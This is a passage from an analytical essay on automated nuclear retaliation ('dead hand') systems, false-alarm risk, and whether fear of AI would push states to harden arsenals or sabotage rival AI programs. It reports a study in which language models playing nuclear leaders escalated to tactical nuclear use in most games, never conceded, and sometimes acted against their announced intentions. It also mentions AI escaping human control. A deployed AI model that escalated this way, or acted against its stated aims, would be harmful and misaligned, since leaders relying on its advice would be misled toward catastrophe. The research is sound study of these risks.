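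| Chance of a real attack in the month | Genuine triggers, independent errors only | Genuine triggers, shared cause once in 1,000 months | Genuine triggers, shared cause once in 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (grave crisis) | 99.99% | 91% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 (ordinary times) | 90% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

An alarm from the same system is therefore fairly trustworthy in a grave crisis but almost worthless as evidence of an attack in ordinary times. A state that builds one should switch it on only when an attack is a serious possibility, which would also shorten the time in which a mistake could happen. With the shared cause at one in a thousand, a system left on for 20 years would have about a 21 percent chance of at least one false trigger. A system switched on for one month every 50 years would have a yearly chance of about 1 in 50,000, well below the 1 in 4,400 at which, in the earlier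 example, a dead hand stops being worth its risk to a state with a good second strike.

Arming the system only in a crisis is less safe than this suggests, as the table's last column shows. Crises make innocent failures more likely, because networks carry more traffic, intruders are more active and conventional fighting may damage shared equipment. If a shared cause occurred once in 100 months of crisis, about half of all triggers would be false.

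People also tend to count the crisis itself as evidence of an attack. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions when it judged a warning, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. In the example, treating one of the three conditions as already met would raise the chance of an independent false trigger from one in a million to one in 10,000.

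A dead hand can reduce its risk of launching by mistake by waiting. If communication faults last an hour on average and follow the exponential distribution that Barrett and colleagues assume for false alarms, about 61 percent would last longer than half an hour, but only about 0.25 percent would last longer than six hours. A system that required six hours of silence before launching would therefore outlast nearly all these faults. However, an attacker would have six more hours to look for the surviving missiles. Waiting would also not help if a terrorist bomb had permanently destroyed the communication links.

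### Why more safeguards can add risk

Adding more checks would not necessarily remove these dangers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the operators do not expect. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. Safety devices can add to the danger because they are more parts that can interact unexpectedly.

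A dead hand with only a few instruments and fixed rules would be simpler than a network of AI programs. But if, like Perimeter, it had no known way to recall an order, its last steps would be very tightly coupled. Requiring six hours of silence at an earlier step would loosen the coupling while people could still correct a mistake.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his examples is the B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968. Its crew was watching the base's warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, they could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If one of the aircraft's bombs had exploded with a nuclear yield near the base, NORAD could have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft while a separate alarm reported a nuclear explosion. The flight was meant to help prevent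 a false alarm, but it could have produced very convincing evidence of an attack.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in a retaliation system.

Adding safeguards to an automated retaliation system can make a mistaken launch more likely. An added part can create a fault that disables the others, which is called common-mode error. For example, a new guard might be working for terrorists, or a new backup network might give an intruder a way into the old one. People may also take less care because they expect others to catch mistakes, which is called social shirking. If one careful officer would stop 90 percent of false triggers, two independent officers should stop 99 percent. But if each relaxed and caught only 60 percent,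 together they would stop 84 percent, fewer than the one careful officer would. Leaders might also approve the use of a dead hand too easily because they trust its explosion sensors.

The third is overcompensation, in which a safer system leads its owner to take greater risks. A government that trusted its dead hand might push harder in a crisis or spend less on warning satellites. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested the three ideas in a computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. The simulation was simple and generic, so it shows that such a backfire is possible but not how often it would happen in a real command system.

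Past close calls cannot show how safe these systems are. Officers caught every known false alarm in time, which might mean that the safeguards work or that the world was lucky. A Hudson Institute paper quotes Sagan's name for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls".

### Published estimates

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. They started with public figures for 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to check possible missile attacks, and either none or two a year at the next, more serious level. They combined these figures with an estimated rate of US–Russian crises, most likely one every 50 years, and the chance that leaders would believe a false alarm and launch.

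Because most of these inputs were uncertain, the researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different values. The average chance of a mistaken launch was 2 percent a year. The median was 0.9 percent, which would add up to about one chance in six over 20 years. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 percent and 7 percent. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

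In the model, crises take up only about one day in 600 but account for about half of the average risk, so a day in a crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch, because no leader has done so. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which nobody launched. This method gives an average of one in three after a single case without a launch, and one in twelve after ten. With so few cases, the starting assumption largely determines the answer, and it probably makes the estimate too high. The researchers concede that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, but the model also leaves out many possible failures, which could make the total too low. Their check against history was also weak, because they could show only that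 37 years without such a war made an average above 8 percent a year unlikely.

The estimate does not include Perimeter. It covers the danger of launching on a false warning, which a dead hand is supposed to reduce. In the model, the median rate of serious warnings from ordinary false alarms is about 17 times the median rate from nuclear terrorism, but terrorism would be one of the main dangers for a dead hand that waits for explosions.

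A mistaken launch is only part of the total risk of nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, describes 14 ways such a war could begin, including deliberate first strikes and the escalation of a conventional war.

### Language models in simulated crises

No one has connected two automated launch systems to see how they would react to each other. The closest evidence comes from games between language models, the AI programs behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a fear of a first strike.

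In each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without knowing what the other would do. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some turns, a simulated accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. That player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games.

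At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. After one side took a nuclear action, anything from an alert to a strike, the other reduced its aggression only 25 percent of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of nuclear strikes limited to military targets in the other. An accident during a diplomatic protest would have done much less harm, so the danger of an error depended on how far the crisis had already escalated.

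Time limits also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models, but in games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. A government that tested an AI adviser only in slow simulated crises might therefore misjudge what it would recommend when a president had minutes to decide.

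The games are much weaker evidence of how often real systems would launch. They had winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, which rewarded escalation. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from the rest of the story. Each pair of models played only a few games. No people played the same game for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

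Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A dead hand with fixed rules would not weigh its reputation or bluff, so the games are more relevant to AI that advises leaders during a crisis, including on whether to activate a dead hand.

### Whether a dead hand is safer than a hurried decision

The main reply to these dangers is that people in a hurry make mistakes too. Barrett reports a view, which he traces to Blair, that Perimeter could be less dangerous than Russian launch on warning. Like Yarynich's argument, this view depends on leaders waiting because they trust that retaliation will follow anyway.

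A dead hand could lower the overall risk of a mistaken launch if it made leaders less likely to act on a false alarm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a month of grave crisis there is a 5 percent chance of a serious false alarm, and that leaders without a dead hand would launch in one such case out of ten. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 5 in 1,000. If leaders who trusted a dead hand would launch in only one case out of fifty, that chance would fall to 1 in 1,000. If the system's own false triggers added another 1 in 1,000, the total would be 2 in 1,000, still lower than without the dead hand.

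If the system's false triggers were ten times as common, the total would be 11 in 1,000, more than twice the risk without it. If the leaders did not trust the system and launched as readily as before, the total would be 6 in 1,000, because the system's errors would add to their own. Barrett sets similar conditions for the benefit. Leaders must be confident in the system, its sensors must be able to tell an American attack from a terrorist bomb, a meteor or an attack by another country, and outsiders must be unable to tamper with it.

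The dead hand must also wait for explosions before launching, which the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would not do. A state such as North Korea has no launch-on-warning policy that a dead hand could replace, so the system would be safer there only if it replaced something riskier, such as giving several officers the authority to launch.

Leaders would also have to recognise a crisis and later agree that it was over. Barrett cites the NATO exercise of November 1983 as a case where only one side thought it was in a crisis. If the Soviet Union had armed an automatic system that month, NATO would have had no reason to be more careful. Switching the system off might be just as hard, as the long duration of Eisenhower's predelegation suggests.

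Announcing that the system was on could warn the other side to be careful, but it could also become a way to pressure them. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that might start a war on any given day until the opponent gave in. A daily chance of 1 in 1,000 would add up to about 3 percent over a month. Johnson suggests that backing down from a danger outside both leaders' control might be less humiliating than yielding to a threat. But a leader who kept the system on to gain an advantage would prolong the risk that arming it only in a crisis is supposed to limit.

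States could also give leaders more time without automating anything. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the median yearly risk of a mistaken launch would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so. Leaders would then have as much time to respond to warnings of a submarine attack as to warnings of land-based missiles. Verifying the submarines' positions without making them easier to attack would be difficult. If a state could manage it, there would be much less haste for a dead hand to prevent, but the system would be as likely as before to trigger by mistake.

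## Whether fear of AI would lead states to secure retaliation, attack AI projects or do both

Goldstein and Salib predict that states that feared being disarmed by AI would first harden their arsenals. The United States might also spread launch authority beyond the president, and more nuclear states might build dead hands. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely, but they think a state might still adopt them if it feared domination enough.

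They do not discuss whether a frightened state would attack the rival's AI program. Other writers expect exactly that.

### The argument that rivals will use sabotage

The best-known case for attacking AI programs is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, summarises and rejects their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

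Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state cannot safely let a rival get far ahead in AI. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could build weapons that nobody could resist, and if it lost control, the AI would endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to disable threatening projects early, by secretly spoiling the computing runs that train new models or, at the extreme, by destroying data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that sought a monopoly would expect sabotage, so none would try.

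In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford lists the premises of the sabotage plan. One is that the first country with superintelligence could use it to build still stronger AI and to improve its cyber attack and defence. If so, sabotage would become harder the longer a rival waited, giving the rival a reason to start early.

The defenders of MAIM also argue that states are already preparing to attack rival AI projects. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little reason to spy on a rival's AI development and plan attacks on its data centres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. This is a convincing argument that states are preparing, but they may still decide not to attack. American officials planned attacks on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, and their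 leaders never ordered one.

### RAND's replies

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier published a critique of MAIM. They thought the threat was not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could block the attack, so the threat might not slow it down. Both sides would watch each other with growing paranoia, in what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

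The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against bombing but weaker against covert operations, since an intruder might spoil a training run by breaking into one network. Rehman and his colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The reply in AI Frontiers is that sabotage would be self-defence, because a bid for AI dominance can itself count as an act of war. Whichever description is fairer, a country that lost a data centre would probably not accept that it had started the conflict.

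The lack of a threshold is harder to answer. A government might have only weeks to notice and decide if AI advanced very quickly, but if progress were slow, no single month's advance would seem worth a war. Mazarr expects slow, uneven progress in many small steps, because scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories still have to make things. He adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. However, a state could quietly degrade a rival's work for years without identifying a decisive moment, so slow progress weakens the case for bombing much more than the case for sabotage.

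Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. He models this on guaranteed nuclear retaliation, which he considers the true source of peace in the Cold War because neither side could strike first without being struck back. He argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes the normal way to keep the balance.

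Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

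Rideout makes a strike less likely to succeed, while a nuclear hedge gives the frightened state less to fear if the rival's program succeeds. In the three-way model used earlier, a strike with an even chance of success could save the frightened state at most 15. If the rival hardened its data centres enough to cut that chance to 20 percent, the strike could save at most 6, and a strike that brought a loss of 10 would no longer be worthwhile. The two measures therefore work best together, with the AI leader protecting its data centres while its rivals protect their arsenals.

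Hardening data centres without reassuring rivals could leave some states unable to sabotage the leader's program. Those that also could not hide their own weapons well would have to accept their decline or adopt a quick and dangerous hedge. Strong defences around the American AI industry might thus make an attack less likely but a North Korean dead hand more likely.

An unsigned blog review of Rideout, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises two other objections. If AI began to improve itself, one country's lead might grow faster than others could adapt, and resilience would only postpone defeat. China might also take American hardening as a sign that the United States expected a confrontation. The risk of alarming China seems manageable if hardening starts years before a crisis. The objection about self-improving AI is more serious, because whether hedges against disarmament can keep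 up also depends on how fast the lead grows.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Arguments about MAIM mostly concern a state that wants to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider a state that already has AGI. They set out the variables that shape pressure for a preventive attack and examine three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same result.

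Theories of preventive war suggest why this could be true. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess whether the rival will succeed, how soon, and whether AGI will be as powerful as people predict, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what its AGI can do. It may also have gained defences that would reduce its losses from retaliation. Goldstein and Salib similarly suggest that a country with the only AGI might attack before its rivals attained their own.

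Certainty can matter more than the size of the stakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one state sees a 10 percent chance of losing 100 to a rival's monopoly, and an attack would work 30 percent of the time. The attack would save it 3 on average. A second state has a monopoly worth only 30, but it sees an 80 percent chance of losing it, and its attack would work half the time, saving it 12 on average. If bombing data centres brings a loss of 10, only the second state would attack.

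Guaranteed retaliation offers limited help to a country whose AI program is attacked. It makes it very dangerous for the state leading in AI to then invade that country or attack its nuclear forces. But the weaker state could still lose its AI program to a conventional raid on its data centres, because the raid would not trigger a system that responds only to nuclear explosions, and few people would believe a threat to answer it with nuclear war.

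The AI research newsletter Import AI summarizes Burdette and Demelash's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Telling leaders how powerful AI could become might therefore make them more willing to attack, but not telling them would leave them unprepared. This dilemma is less severe for a state that can protect its nuclear arsenal, because its advisers can warn of the danger and also propose a response other than war.

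### Finding an AI program and setting it back

The American discussion of attacks became more specific in August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse the decision to act against a Chinese AGI program, including when and how to do it, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

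TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his more aggressive options. One is to sabotage China's systems through infiltration or cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last is to destroy them with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous.

Stokes is more cautious than that headline suggests. He doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a country could still fail to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. He also recommends AI talks with China.

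The Chinese reaction largely ignored this. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that China would not let the idea succeed. The commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do after an attack, but it suggests that publicly discussing such attacks gives China a reason to protect its AI program, which would make an attack harder.

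An attacker would first have to know which program to attack. The largest data centres are easy to see in satellite photographs, but what their computers are working on is not visible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible errors. A state might miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or it might mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it.

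The second error could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects and one of them is dangerous. An intelligence agency that recognised the dangerous one 80 percent of the time, but wrongly flagged each harmless one 10 percent of the time, would flag 0.8 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones on average, so fewer than one warning in three would be correct. Stokes recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, which might improve these odds. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at an identifiable moment.

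In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the strikes knocked some American military systems offline, though it gives no details. The strikes show that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, but they are poor evidence that an attack could stop a country from developing AGI. The centres provided cloud computing and stood in small states close to Iran. Interrupting a service is much easier than ending a research program spread over a large country with strong air defences.

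In one respect, an attack on AI is easier than a disarming strike. An attacker that destroys 90 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons may still suffer catastrophic retaliation, but destroying 90 percent of its computing power would greatly slow its AI training. A training run that took three months on all the rival's computers would take thirty months on the remaining tenth. But the rival would keep its researchers and their methods, and could keep copies of its finished models almost anywhere, since the files fit on a few storage drives. Bombing could therefore delay the next model but not eliminate existing ones, so an attacker would have to strike before the rival finished the system the attacker feared.

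### How long each side would need

A state with enough time could avoid this problem by protecting its arsenal. The following cases, described earlier, give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Measure | Work began | Ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American instructions for predelegated launch | 1957 | End of 1959 | About 2 years |
| Polaris missile submarine, United States | 1956 | November 1960 | About 4 years |
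| Perimeter, Soviet Union | August 1974 | January 1985 | More than 10 years |
| *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine designed for Poseidon, Russia | 2014 | Still in sea trials in August 2026 | More than 12 years |

Predelegation took two years only because officials spent that long working out detailed instructions, which a leader in a hurry could skip. Polaris was a crash program by a rich country, and most states would take longer. If a rival needed two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, as Pimpale estimates, a state that waited until those preparations had begun could reliably complete only the first hedge in the table in time.

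If the rival's capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a hedge that takes two years would have an 80 percent chance of being ready first. The chance would be 60 percent for a hedge that takes four years and 20 percent for one that takes eight. Sabotage that delayed the capability by two years would raise these chances to 100, 80 and 40 percent.

In the three-way model, raising the good hedge's chance of being ready from 60 to 80 percent would be worth 4.8. That is more than the loss of 2 assumed for covert sabotage, but less than 10, the smallest loss assumed for a strike. A state that needed time would therefore have reason to build submarines and covertly sabotage its rival's AI, but not to bomb it.

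It could also predelegate launch authority until the submarines were ready. Either sabotage or predelegation could cover the gap, but sabotage might start a war with the rival, and predelegation might start one by accident. The United States kept predelegation in place for years after its own gap had closed. Leaders may prefer predelegation because nobody outside the government needs to know about it.

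AI could also shorten building times, but only for a country with access to good AI. A state far behind its rival would have to build its hedge at the old pace.

### What a secure arsenal does not protect

Even guaranteed nuclear retaliation would leave a state exposed to many other losses. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. A country with AGI could win such wars far more easily and might start more of them, while taking care not to invade nuclear states. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

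Stokes lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It could increase economic growth, give one country influence over what people around the world read and see, create new military capabilities, escape human control, or have political effects that follow from the other four. A secure second strike protects against only part of the danger from new military capabilities. It cannot keep a country rich, and it does not protect against an AI that nobody controls, because there would be no government to deter.

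Fear of losing control of AI is the best argument for expecting sabotage even among states with excellent nuclear hedges. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include loss of control among the dangers that would justify sabotage, and no nuclear hedge reduces that danger. Mazarr answers that the likelier dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, are serious but separate, and that states would not remedy them by attacking each other's AI programs. He suggests that the United States and China cooperate against risks they both fear. His answer seems right for terrorism but is less convincing if one government believes that the other is about to switch on a system it cannot control.

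A state with secure retaliation can still lose enough from a rival's AI to justify small attacks. Suppose its arsenal is completely safe, but it sees a 40 percent chance that the rival's AI will make it lose 20 units of wealth and influence. Sabotage with an even chance of success would prevent an expected loss of 4 units. A covert operation with an expected loss of 2 units would therefore be worth doing, but a bombing raid with an expected loss of 10 would not.

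### Four states in different positions

Russia already has more of the hedges than any other state, but it has little prospect of matching American or Chinese AI. Sabotage would delay its rivals without helping it catch up, and Russia would have to repeat it indefinitely. Russia would still benefit from each delay, and because it has few advanced data centres, it would lose little if its rivals sabotaged them in return. Russia will probably keep strengthening its hedges and may add covert attacks on foreign AI projects.

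China can compete in AI, so it has a valuable industry to lose in a sabotage campaign. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. If Chinese leaders see the race as gradual, they have time to build slower hedges that do not weaken their control, such as silos and submarines. An American attack on China's AI program could quickly change this by persuading them that an attack on their nuclear forces might follow.

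North Korea has fewer hedges than Russia and lacks an AI industry like China's. It could not bomb American data centres with conventional weapons, but its capable hackers might try to disrupt them. If it became more afraid of AI, it would probably go beyond its 2022 law and give more officers authority to launch nuclear weapons, or automate part of the launch process. Making either change secretly would cost little, and other countries could find it hard to detect.

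The United States has the least reason to fear for its arsenal, because most of its deployed warheads are on submarines and its companies lead in AI. That lead also makes it the country most likely to have a monopoly to preserve, so Burdette and Demelash's finding applies to it more than to the others, at least while the lead lasts. An American promise not to attack foreign AI programs, as Mazarr proposes, would address this danger directly. But other governments would have reason to doubt the promise, because a later president could withdraw it.

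### Whether a secure arsenal makes sabotage easier

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. If two countries are sure that neither would start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight at lower levels. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir. Many scholars think Pakistan's new weapons made its leaders bolder, though others blame the leaders' poor judgement.

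Secure nuclear retaliation could make a state more willing to sabotage a rival's AI projects, because a rival that knows it cannot escape retaliation is less likely to answer a cyberattack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. But secure retaliation also gives the state less to fear from the rival's AI, and so less reason to sabotage it.

Invented numbers can show how the two effects compare. Suppose sabotage brings a direct loss of 2 and a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 300, for a total expected loss of 5. If a secure arsenal cuts the chance of war to 0.2 percent, the total falls to 2.6. For a state that fears being disarmed, sabotage would prevent a loss of 15 without a secure arsenal but only 3 with one. Its net gain from sabotage would fall from 10 to 0.4, which almost removes the reason to act. For a state that only wants to protect its economy, sabotage would prevent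 a loss of 4 either way, so a secure arsenal would turn a net loss of 1 into a net gain of 1.4.

Securing retaliation would therefore discourage sabotage by states that fear being disarmed, but might encourage it by states competing for wealth and influence. Nobody knows which motive would be stronger. Root finds that the two countries sabotage each other when they play his basic game only once, and a guaranteed second strike would not by itself change the economic incentives in that game. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, the greatest danger also came from confident teams that could hack their rival.

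A state that combined sabotage with an automated retaliation system would face a further danger, because malware that escaped from a data centre could reach military networks. A government that found it there during a crisis might think a decapitation attack had begun and switch on its own automated retaliation system. In the three-way model, a state with a good hedge gains only 1 by adding covert sabotage. If the sabotage raised the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1.5 in 10,000, the state would do better to rely on its hedge alone.
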